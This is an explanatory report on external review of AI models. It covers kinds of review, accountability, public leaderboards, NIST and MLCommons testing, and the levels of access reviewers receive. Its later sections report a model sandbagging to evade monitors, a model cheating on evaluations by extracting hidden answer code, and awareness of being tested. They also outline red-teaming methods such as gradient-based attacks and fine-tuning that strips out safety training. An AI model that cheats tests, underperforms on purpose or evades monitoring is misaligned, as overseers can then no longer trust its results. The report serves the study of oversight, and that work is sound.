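# Submitting AI models for external review: access, independence, publication and accountability

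## What submitting an AI model for external review means

In an external review of an artificial intelligence (AI) model, people who do not work for the model's developer examine the model or the practices around it. A developer submits a model by choosing to give these reviewers the model, or access to it, for this purpose. The developer may be a single researcher who enters a small model in a public ranking, or a company with thousands of staff. The reviewer may be a non-profit research group, a commercial testing firm, a university team or a government institute.

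Huo reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, amid doubts about the science of testing and the evaluators' independence. According to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026), leading US companies have agreed with the White House to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Submitting a model may make a developer answerable to someone for what it does next, or it may only add to what is known about the model.

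### Models, products and system cards

A model is a mathematical function that takes an input, such as a typed question, and computes an output, such as an answer. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers that training adjusts. A large model has billions of them. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it, for instance by training it to stop refusing harmful requests. Some developers publish the weights, so anyone can examine these "open-weight" models without asking the developer. Most of the strongest models are "closed-weight", meaning that the developer keeps the weights on its own machines and customers send requests over the internet. Submission matters most for closed-weight models, because outsiders see only what the developer decides to show them.

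A checkpoint is a saved version of a model at one point in its training. Reviewers who test a model before release often receive an early checkpoint, and the developer may continue training the model after the review. The reviewers' findings apply to the released model only to the extent that the two versions are similar.

The public uses a product, or system, built on the model. ChatGPT, for example, combines OpenAI's models with standing instructions, filters that block some requests, tools such as web search, and monitoring of accounts. Good filters may make it hard to misuse a model that gives dangerous answers on its own, while a model that looks harmless in a chat window may do damage once somebody connects it to a company's email and files. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of judging the whole system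 from a test of one part. It also warns that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers constantly change their models and the surrounding software.

People outside the company usually learn about external testing from the system card, which the developer writes and publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. In their survey of practice up to December 2025, Brundage and colleagues found that some cards mentioned outside evaluators only in general terms, some did not name them, and details of the testing methods were often missing.

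### Four kinds of review

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Every model gets the same tasks, so reviewers can compare scores, and they need little more than the ability to send questions and read the replies. However, it is hard to know what a score measures. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives an example from cybersecurity. Testers often use "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice computer to find a hidden piece of text. A high score may reflect skill at puzzles more than the ability to attack a real network.

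In adversarial testing, also called red teaming, testers have no fixed tasks and try to make the safeguards fail by any means a malicious user might try. They might use prompts that get round the model's training to refuse, long conversations that gradually weaken the safeguards, or unusual notation for a chemical compound that a filter would otherwise catch. They then report the failures they found. Finding none proves little because, as the Forum concedes, the outcome depends heavily on the testers' skill and the worst attacks may come to light only after release.

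An audit uses non-public information to check a developer's claims or practices against a stated standard. It can examine the company as well as the model. If a company has promised that only staff who need the weights can reach them, questioning the model won't show whether the company keeps that promise; an auditor has to look at access records and talk to employees. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company, though they think the top two levels are not yet feasible. Auditing in their full sense did not exist when they wrote, but they counted a review by METR, a non-profit testing organisation, among the first examples at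 the lowest level. METR reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage.

An audit may assure less than the word suggests, because the standard it uses may be weak or narrow. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group, cites a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

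An investigation after an incident starts from harm, or a near miss, and works back to the cause. Investigators need logs, records of decisions and interviews with staff, and may need these more than the model itself. Developers discuss this kind of review least, but reviewers have begun to ask for it. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum with more than 100 signatories, calls on all frontier companies to let independent evaluators assess significant incidents of real-world harm, as well as the companies' systems and their training, deployment and oversight practices.

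### How developers describe external testing

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the fullest account by a single company, divides external testing into three forms. One is independent evaluation, in which outside teams apply their own methods to a question about the model. For GPT-5, the topics included offensive hacking, planning laboratory work, and "scheming", meaning covertly pursuing aims the developer did not intend. One test was the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio.

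In a methodology review, outsiders examine how a company reached its conclusions but do not repeat its experiments. OpenAI chose this for gpt-oss, a model whose weights it planned to publish. Its staff had tried to make the model more dangerous through further training, to estimate the worst that a malicious user could do with a downloaded copy. Few organisations outside the large companies could run such an experiment, so the reviewers spent several weeks examining the methods and results instead. They recommended changes, and OpenAI made some of them.

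The remaining form is expert probing, in which specialists use the model on realistic tasks and report through surveys. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a panel of experts tried biological scenarios on a helpful-only model, a version trained to answer even harmful requests. They scored how much the answers would help a novice compared with someone like themselves.

The Frontier Model Forum sorts reviews by purpose. "Confirmation" means checking the developer's own work, as the gpt-oss reviewers did. "Robustness" means testing the same safety claims by different methods, as OpenAI's independent evaluators do. "Supplementation" means giving the developer expertise or extra labor, and expert probing is similar. The Forum says supplementation is less about evaluating safety claims than about designing tests the developer could not design alone. A company can therefore report a lot of outside involvement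 without anyone having checked its conclusions.

Both documents present developers' views, so they are good evidence of what companies do and how they see it, but weaker evidence that those practices are enough. The Forum excludes wider auditing and regulatory compliance from its scope, and OpenAI's three forms do not include investigating an incident. In the Forum's account, developers also engage the reviewers, at the times and depths most likely to yield useful results, and reviewers should receive only the information they need.

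### Why developers submit, and why they hesitate

The most straightforward reason for external review is expertise. An AI company may have few people who know how a pathogen behaves in a laboratory or how a criminal group breaks into a bank, and some of the relevant knowledge is classified. Outsiders are also less likely to share the assumptions of the team that built the model.

External review can also warn a company of faults that it would rather not learn about from a customer, a newspaper or a court. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government institutes found safety problems when they tested models before release, and that the developers then addressed them.

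External review can also make a developer's safety claims more credible. Hospitals and ministries that want to buy AI systems cannot easily check those claims, and neither can insurers. Brundage and colleagues argue that this puts careful developers at a disadvantage, because they pay for precautions while careless ones make the same claims at lower cost. A trusted outside check would show buyers the difference, and could later serve as evidence in court that the company had taken reasonable care. The argument holds if buyers can tell a rigorous review from a lenient one, but few currently can, so a lenient review may give a developer just as much credibility for less money. Several of the paper's many co-authors work for organisations that test or certify products and would gain from wider auditing. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment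 could protect AI companies more than people.

A developer also has to weigh the risk to its trade secrets. Training methods and internal test results are very valuable to competitors, and a reviewer may need to see some of them to replicate a test properly. Leaks are a related risk, and a leak of the model's weights is more serious because nobody can recall a stolen copy. Descriptions of how to defeat a safeguard are also dangerous if they reach people who would misuse them. Developers respond with confidentiality agreements, security requirements and limits on access, which limit what a reviewer can find.

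Review also takes time. Replication and adversarial testing require staff and computing power, often in the weeks before a launch, when a rival may be about to release its own product. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on companies' internal safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early to meet launch dates, and an outside team working to the same dates would probably face it too. Because only the developers who take part bear this burden, Brundage and colleagues want participation to be wide.

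Companies cite bad publicity less often in their own explanations, but the concern is easy to understand. A developer that allows testing risks a damaging finding, which a competitor can avoid by submitting nothing. OpenAI requires outside assessors to get its approval before they publish, and gives confidentiality and factual accuracy as the reasons, but the contract excerpts it has released do not limit refusals to those two grounds.

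### Accountability and transparency

Companies and governments often present external review as a form of accountability, a term that is used very broadly. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, proposed a narrower meaning in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He had European Union institutions in mind, but his definition also works well for companies. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which might be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a superior, can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

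Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires the possibility of sanctions. Some think it is enough for the actor to report and defend itself in a debate. Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of sanctions, because this separates being held to account from handing over information without commitment. He prefers the broader word "consequences", since an actor can suffer a veto or public disgrace as well as a fine, and the forum need not impose the penalty itself. In many countries, an ombudsman can only expose a failing and suggest a remedy, and leaves it to parliament to put pressure on the minister. Most reviewers of AI models are in a similar position, but it is often unclear who would put pressure on the developer.

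Voluntarily submitting a model for review may count as accountability in Bovens's sense, since he allows that an obligation can be self-imposed and gives voluntary audits as an example. But he excludes actors who are free to give whatever account they please, and a developer that can choose which model to submit and stop when it likes comes close to this. Accountability in his sense also looks back at conduct, whereas advice that feeds into a future decision is consultation. On this view, much testing before release is consultation, and it becomes accountability only if the developer must afterwards justify what it did with the results. An investigation after an incident fits the definition much better.

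Transparency means only that information is available, and the gpt-oss review shows that it can exist without accountability. OpenAI published which recommendations it had adopted and its reasons for declining the others, which is more candid than many system cards. But the reviewers could only recommend, and the arrangement OpenAI describes gave nobody outside the company the power to insist on a declined recommendation or hold back the release.

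For Bovens, accountability requires a particular forum that can question the actor. A scattered readership cannot do that, although readers could take their business elsewhere and Bovens does count bad publicity as a consequence. Accountability can also exist with little transparency. For example, a regulator with the power to stop a release could hold a developer to account using a confidential report.

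### From the 2023 commitments to the 2026 accord

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven American companies. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised internal and external red teaming, public reports on significant new models, and bounties or prizes for outsiders who found weaknesses. They also promised to guard unreleased weights as core intellectual property, so the commitments already contained a tension between outside access and secrecy. Promises about particular models covered only those more powerful overall than any then released, including GPT-4, and the companies intended to keep them until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), published the same day, noted that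 the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. In Bovens's terms, the companies were actors that had promised to explain themselves but had no forum to answer to.

Governments began offering to fill the role that November, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. According to the chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), political leaders and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI recognised the importance of working together to test the next generation of models, before and after deployment. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, to do such testing. The statement does not require any company to hand over any particular model.

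The first formal American agreements followed in August 2024, when Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum under which the US AI Safety Institute would receive access to major new models before and after their public release. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, announced the agreements in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

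Governments have since made further agreements and passed some laws, but the main American arrangement is still voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). It goes further than the 2023 text by centring on independent audits and internal controls. Duball describes it as a self-regulatory framework in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. President Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026). Rivals would make an odd forum because, although they have the expertise to ask each other hard questions, they share an interest in not having to answer them.

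### Questions to put to a submission

Readers told that outsiders have reviewed a model can ask what the developer handed over, who reviewed it, what was published, and who had to act on the findings. A public announcement may answer only some of these questions. When NIST announced the American agreements of 2024, it named the material to be reviewed (major new models, before and after release) and the reviewer (a government institute), but it did not promise that the results would be published. The institute planned to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements, but the announcement mentions no duty on either company to follow it.

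## How independent researchers and small developers submit models

A developer with no safety team and no contract with an evaluator can still have outsiders test a model. It can publish the weights, enter a public leaderboard, send the model to a benchmark operator or join a government test programme. All four routes were open in 2026, although some accept few models and most measure something other than danger. Only some let the developer withhold a bad score.

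### Publishing weights on Hugging Face

The company Hugging Face runs the Hub, a website that hosts model weights and datasets. A developer uploads the weights with a page describing the model, and anyone can then download and test it. In February 2026 the company launched Community Evals, a system for collecting test scores. InfoQ (2026) reported that the system started with three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, so it did not initially collect safety scores.

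Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results* explains how to publish a model's test score. Anyone who has tested a model on a benchmark writes the score in a short file and proposes adding the file to the model's page. The score appears on that page and on the benchmark's leaderboard. The guide mentions no fee, so the main cost is the computing power for the test. Hugging Face usually accepts the result without checking it. It marks a score as "verified" only if the test ran on its own computing service with a standard testing program. A "community" label means that somebody has proposed the score and the developer has not accepted it.

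InfoQ notes that developers can close these proposals or hide results on their own pages. A bad score may therefore disappear from where most users would look, but the person who found it still has the weights and can publish the score elsewhere.

Hugging Face used to offer something closer to an outside test with its Open LLM Leaderboard, for which the company itself ran a fixed set of benchmarks on open models that developers submitted. In March 2025, burtenshaw announced on the site that the leaderboard was retired and pointed readers to community-maintained leaderboards.

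### Ranking by public vote

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. A statistical method, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the votes into scores, so that beating a strong opponent counts for more than beating a weak one. Leaving ties aside, the chance that model A beats model B is 1/(1 + 10^((B − A)/400)), where A and B are their scores. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of votes, and one with a 20-point lead about 53%.

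Arena's policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, treats released and unreleased models differently. For a released model, the developer gives Arena access and Arena collects at least 1,000 votes. The developer cannot stop the test once it has begun, and Arena publishes the score. An unreleased model appears under an anonymous label, and Arena sends the score privately to the developer before removing the model. A developer who fears a bad score can therefore test a model before release and keep the result private.

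The policy mentions no fee, but the developer must keep a launched model available for at least 30 days. Arena gives developers conversation data from pre-release tests, which they can use to improve their models. The votes measure which answers people prefer. A model that helps with a dangerous request may well beat one that refuses, so a high rank is weak evidence of safety.

### Safety grades from MLCommons

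MLCommons, a non-profit consortium, runs a safety benchmark called AILuminate. It sends a chatbot prompts in 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm and indiscriminate weapons, and uses other AI models to judge whether each reply breaks the benchmark's rules. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, a developer applies through a form and does not hand over code or weights, because the test needs only black-box access. The developer can practise on 12,000 public prompts. The official test uses another 12,000 that MLCommons keeps hidden, and the developer receives only a grade report. The report does not show which prompts the model failed, since that would give away part of the test.

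The grades run from Poor to Excellent and compare the model with a reference system built from small open-weight models that did well on the benchmark. If the reference broke the rules in 2% of its replies, a model would earn Good with a rate between 1% and 3%, Fair between 3% and 6%, and Poor above 6%. Excellent requires a rate below 0.1%, regardless of the reference's rate. MLCommons concedes that a chatbot could score well by refusing everything, because the benchmark doesn't measure usefulness. The safety test also uses single prompts, so it would miss safeguards that weaken over a long conversation.

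A developer can avoid a bad public grade by stopping after the practice test. MLCommons' *Technical Users* allows only official results to be published, and developers are not required to take the official test. MLCommons has also tested some prominent models on its own initiative, but it let their developers opt out. Its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* names three systems, from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA, whose developers had either prohibited benchmarking or asked for the results to be omitted.

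MLCommons had benchmarked 109 models by May 2026, according to its page *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*. The same page lists Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI among the organisations whose staff have worked on the benchmark. In response to concerns about conflicts of interest, MLCommons points to its open process and its directors' legal duties to the organisation. In June it was still inviting developers to enquire about testing, without stating a price.

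### Government tests

NIST, the American standards agency, opened a public test programme called the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) in the summer of 2026. The first three tests cover controlling quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures that can hold single electrons), checking human genetic variants, and recognising emergencies in images. None of them measures whether a model is dangerous. The programme launched with results from one model and room for "a very limited number" of others in the first phase (NIST, 2026). NIST tests models in the order they arrive.

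NIST's *FAQs* state that anyone who accepts the rules may enter a model that works with the programme's interface, and they mention no fee. NIST tests the models on secret data, so developers cannot train on the answers, and it protects submitted models as sensitive government information. After submitting a model, a developer cannot choose which results to show, because NIST posts the results for all submitted systems and names the organisations behind them, according to its *AITE Overview*.

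NIST has used similar rules for years in its tests of face recognition software. NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* gives the procedure for software that finds faces in video:

1. The developer signs a participation agreement.
2. It wraps its software in a standard interface, written in the programming language C++, so that NIST can run every entry in the same way.
3. It runs the software through a validation package from NIST, which also bundles the files for submission.
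4. It encrypts the bundle and sends NIST a link to download it.

Entry is free, but a developer needs engineers who can do the second step. The 2021 version of NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* rules out anonymous entry and states that the results will carry the developer's name. In the main tracks, NIST accepts one submission per developer every four months, so a developer can't enter dozens of versions at once and keep the one that scores best by chance.

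In December 2019 NIST published a report on how face recognition error rates differed between demographic groups. The tests covered nearly 200 algorithms, according to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations*. In one-to-one matching, where software decides whether two photographs show the same person, many algorithms wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. Some algorithms from Asian developers had no such gap between Asian and white faces, so the gap was not inevitable. These results apply to the software of 2019. An advantage of submitting software to an independent tester is that the tester can investigate questions the developers did not choose, as NIST did here.

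The programme is still running. NIST split it in 2023 into one set of tests for verifying identity and another for analysing images, but left the submission procedures unchanged. Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade* reported a pause in 2025, but its *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* recorded new entrants again by March 2026. Developers accept public, named results partly because their customers want them. Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms?* describes NIST testing as a requirement for many contracts. NIST doesn't endorse or forbid any algorithm, but a bad result can lose a developer a sale. Chatbot developers seldom have customers who require leaderboard results.

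### Private testing and Llama 4

Arena had no equivalent of NIST's four-month rule. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied about two million Arena votes, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They also collected 5,800 individual comparisons from January to March 2025 to find out who was testing models under anonymous labels. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard in the run-up to Llama 4's release, and 43 counting the image leaderboard. Google had 10, the small company Reka had one, and no academic laboratory had any. Developers could compare the private scores and publish only the best.

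Testing many variants can inflate a score, but Llama 4 Maverick's score on Arena also belonged to a different model from the one people could download. In April 2025 Arena's operator said, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, that Meta had customised the version on its leaderboard to appeal to human voters. The operator wrote that Meta should have made this clearer, and it added the version Meta had published on Hugging Face so that voters could judge that one too.

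Private testing also gives developers data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the leaderboard, while 83 open-weight models together had received less than a third. They also trained a model on mixtures containing different shares of this data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited gains on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters. This is a fair objection to the experiment, but it doesn't address the unequal access to data.

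Several of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, a company that competes on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer comparisons than closed models did.

### Why the best of many scores is too high

Suppose a model's true score is 1,200, and its test results vary around that score with a standard deviation of 10 points because voters and prompts differ. About two thirds of results will then fall between 1,190 and 1,210. The developer enters five identical copies under different names, and they score 1,193, 1,204, 1,188, 1,212 and 1,201. Their average is 1,199.6, but the developer publishes only the highest score, which is 12 points above the true one, and discards the rest.

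If μ is the true score and σ the standard deviation, the best of N copies scores μ + c × σ on average, where c is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. The value of c is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten and about 2 for 27. With a standard deviation of 10, the best of two copies scores about 6 points too high, the best of ten about 15, and the best of 27 about 20.

When variants differ in quality, as they usually do, part of the gain is real. If the true scores of ten variants also have a standard deviation of 10 points, the winner will score about 22 points above the group's average, with half of that lead due to a better model and half to luck. Arena makes a version of this argument in its reply, pointing out that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

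Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B to the live leaderboard. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer can exploit this noise by publishing only the higher score.

Arena's case is stronger on the size of the effect. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. The paper's simulation gave much larger numbers, but they are inconsistent. A summary gives about 100 points for 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points for 20. Arena also points out that the researchers chose the spread of scores in the simulation themselves. The simulation therefore shows the direction of the bias but doesn't establish its size.

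The two sides also disagree about whether the practice was secret. LMSYS (2024), the leaderboard's operator at the time, had said publicly that it would test unreleased models anonymously and share the results privately. Arena cites this as proof that it had no hidden policy, and adds that any developer could enter as many variants as its capacity allowed. However, Arena promised in its reply that a future policy would "explicitly state" that developers may test several variants. A small developer reading the 2024 text could easily have missed that option.

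After the criticism, LMArena began marking scores as provisional when a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel. Under the 2026 policy, the score of any model tested anonymously before release is preliminary until enough new votes come in. Developers who want an early listing must also confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one they will release. Singh and colleagues had asked for a published cap on private variants, perhaps three at a time, and for permanent publication of every score, but Arena adopted neither. New votes can correct a lucky score within weeks, but they do not undo the publicity of a launch, and the discarded results stay private.

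### What open weights change

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't control who reviews it. Anyone with suitable hardware can test the model, look inside it or train it further, without an account that the developer could close. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, evaluated several models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its weights. Gray Swan, a security startup, also tests such models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, had 78 model reports in December 2026, and the company promises to publish every result. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that open-weight models fared worst.

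But reviewers who have permission to test a model may have no reason to do it. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) found that no mechanism ensured that even major models were tested on existing safety benchmarks. It cites a count of 102 such benchmarks published since 2018, of which developers had used only 12 on the leading models by March 2024. Reviewers have even less reason to test an unknown researcher's model, which may stay on the Hub for years without any safety testing.

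Review also tends to come too late, because most reviews on this route happen after release. If a tester finds a serious fault in a closed-weight model, the company can add a filter, retrain the model or switch it off. The developer of an open-weight model can delete the download page and publish a corrected version, but it cannot fix or withdraw the copies people already have, so it has a greater need for review before release.

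### What to ask of a lone researcher

The case for light duties is that compliance is expensive for small developers and most small models pose little risk. A student who publishes a small translation model cannot pay for an audit, and an auditor would find little to worry about. Requirements that a large company can meet by hiring one more employee might stop the student from publishing. Research would then depend more on the companies whose models are hardest to examine.

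The harm a model can do depends on its abilities, not on the size of its team. One person can train a powerful open-weight model to stop refusing dangerous requests and upload the result in an afternoon. An exemption from review based only on staff numbers or revenue would cover that person too.

Some testing is now cheap enough to expect from nearly everyone. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks across 192 language models, using statistical methods that can pick out the most informative questions. For several of the benchmarks, about ten of these questions were enough to estimate the full score, which cut the cost by 97–99%. The savings apply to running existing tests. Designing a test for a new danger still takes expertise, and a shortened test measures only what the original benchmark measured.

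It is therefore reasonable to ask a lone researcher to run a standard safety test before publishing a general-purpose model and to report every score. The researcher should also identify the exact checkpoint tested, name the model it was built on, and give an address where people can report faults. These tasks take hours or days. Demanding a paid audit, on-site outside evaluators, on-call incident staff or an experiment like OpenAI's on gpt-oss would be unreasonable.

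The exception should depend on what the model can do. Anyone who removes the safeguards from one of the strongest open-weight models, or trains a model specifically on dangerous biology, should get an expert review before release, and should not publish the weights if no reviewer is available. This will sometimes block useful work, because few reviewers have time for individuals. That loss is worth accepting in these few cases because published weights cannot be recalled if the release turns out to be a mistake.

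## What a large developer hands over: the model, information and time

A company that keeps its model's weights private decides what outsiders can see in each review. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides this access into three parts: use of the model, information about it, and time. More of one only partly makes up for less of another. For example, a reviewer who has read every training document but can only send prompts may still miss a backdoor, which is a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, and one who has the weights for only two days will barely begin to use them.

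### The argument that queries are not enough

Much of the debate over access goes back to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). As far as the public knew at the time, outside reviewers of closed models mostly had black-box access, meaning they could only send inputs and read outputs. Some in the industry thought this was enough. In 2021, Google had told European lawmakers that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code, and gave input and output testing as an example.

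Casper and colleagues object first that nobody can try more than a tiny share of the possible inputs. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 different ten-token prompts, so reviewers have to guess which ones matter. Although a single query can prove that a fault exists, no finite number of queries can prove that there are none. A backdoor that responds to one odd phrase will probably go undetected.

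Black-box access also prevents reviewers from telling which part of a system produced a response. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a toxin, the refusal may come from the model or from a filter in front of it. The difference matters because a thief who steals the weights does not get the filter. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct those answers without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking a model to explain its answers helps little, because models' explanations often don't match how they reached their answers.

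*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. The same test works on any model, and reviewers can repeat it easily with less risk of a leak. The paper also claims that the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. This is too strong, since the results cover only the prompts reviewers tried, and a model that can detect testing may behave differently elsewhere. The argument for black-box access as a minimum is compatible with the view that it is insufficient for many audits. The practical question is which safety claims require more access.

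Several co-authors on Casper's paper worked for Apollo Research, an evaluator that would benefit from deeper access. The paper's argument about finite queries does not depend on who makes it, but its case for particular white-box methods needs evidence from real models.

### What each kind of access to the model adds

The minimum a developer can offer before release is access to the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets the reviewer's software send requests. This access is useful mainly because the reviewer may find a dangerous ability before the public has it. After release, anyone with an account can test the product, but filters may hide what the model can do, and request limits may leave too little data for reliable statistics.

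Switching off the filters lets a reviewer find out which layer of protection stopped a harmful request and what would happen if that layer failed. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI went further and gave the British and American government institutes several versions of their filters, with details such as known weaknesses and the scores the filters assigned.

Even with the filters switched off, the model is still trained to refuse, so a reviewer who asks it about growing a pathogen may get a hundred refusals and learn nothing about its knowledge of the subject. A helpful-only model answers, so testing one gives a better estimate of the worst that could happen if someone defeated the safeguards. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it received both the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version.

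METR also received the model's raw chain of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem, before it answers. Companies may show customers only a summary of this text. The full version helps a reviewer tell whether a model failed a task because it lacked the ability or because it held back. It can also reveal evaluation awareness, and METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment.

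Access to a model's chain of thought may be losing value. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra can control its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol could, and is less likely to write anything incriminating there. When OpenAI's testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without the monitors noticing. The tests were artificial, and Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often overall than its predecessor. Still, a reviewer who relies on such a model's visible reasoning has weaker grounds for concluding that it did its best.

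Output probabilities can let a reviewer measure rare behaviour with far fewer requests. A language model writes one token at a time, after computing a probability for every token it could write next. Ordinary access shows only the token it picked. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 tries. A reviewer who asks 1,000 times still has a 37% chance of never seeing it (0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37). If the API reports the probability of each token in a given text, the reviewer can multiply the probabilities for that answer and get the figure of one in 1,000 from a single request. This works only for an answer the reviewer can write down in advance, so it helps much less with a task like breaking into a network, where many different sequences of steps would count as success.

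A reviewer who is allowed to fine-tune the model, meaning to train it further on their own data, can bring out abilities that safety training has hidden but not removed. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. A reviewer who can only send prompts will find a hidden ability only if one of the prompts happens to trigger it. This access matters most when customers will also be able to fine-tune the model, or when there is a serious risk that its weights will be stolen.

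With full white-box access, a reviewer can compute gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would change the output, and use them to adjust the input step by step until the model fails. Without the weights, the reviewer has to estimate the gradients from many queries. Gradient-based search is harder to apply to text than to images because words can't be changed by small amounts, but it produces strings of apparent nonsense that a human tester would rarely think of. Reviewers who lack this access can partly compensate by developing attacks on an open model and then trying them on the closed one. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed this way.

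A reviewer with white-box access can also change the model's internal activity directly, without finding a prompt that would produce the change. If the model still behaves well, the reviewer can be more confident in it than after testing with prompts alone. A failure is harder to interpret, because real inputs might never cause the altered state.

Casper and colleagues give an example of what reading a model's internal activity could add. Suppose an auditor worries that a model tells conservative and liberal users what each group wants to hear. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect answers and look for bias. White-box access also lets the auditor train a simple classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's internal activity. If the classifier fails, the model is unlikely to be adjusting its answers to the user's politics.

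The authors concede that how to analyze large models thoroughly with such methods is an unsolved problem. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on closed models, so the evidence for it came from open ones.

### Information about the model and the company

Reviewers cannot answer some questions by examining the model alone. For these they need what Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box" access, which includes access to training data, computer code, internal test results and records of decisions.

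From the training data, a reviewer can learn which dangerous subjects a model was trained on and which the company tried to exclude, and so which subjects to focus tests on. Examining the data can also reveal problems that tests of the finished model would miss. Researchers who examined widely used public datasets found hateful material and images of child sexual abuse that others had overlooked. A company worried about secrecy could disclose only the topics it excluded. A more open company could disclose how much of the data covers dangerous subjects, or let reviewers search the dataset under supervision.

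Details of a model's design can support conclusions that testing alone could not. In its June 2026 progress report, METR (2026) used information about the architecture of each company's most capable model to conclude that none could carry out long chains of step-by-step reasoning without writing them down. Observing a model for months could not have ruled out hidden reasoning in the same way. The conclusion made METR more confident that monitoring the written reasoning would work.

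A reviewer also needs to know how the company will deploy the model, including its tools and its system prompt. The system prompt contains standing instructions, which may be why the model declines certain questions.

Internal test results help reviewers avoid repeating what the company has already done. Full transcripts are more useful than scores, since they can show whether a model did badly because it lacked the ability or because the test was poor. Companies often give less. In one evaluation, OpenAI gave METR only a statement that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own.

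METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much an outside conclusion can depend on this information. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the time a skilled person needs for software tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Leaving out the attempts with cheating gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

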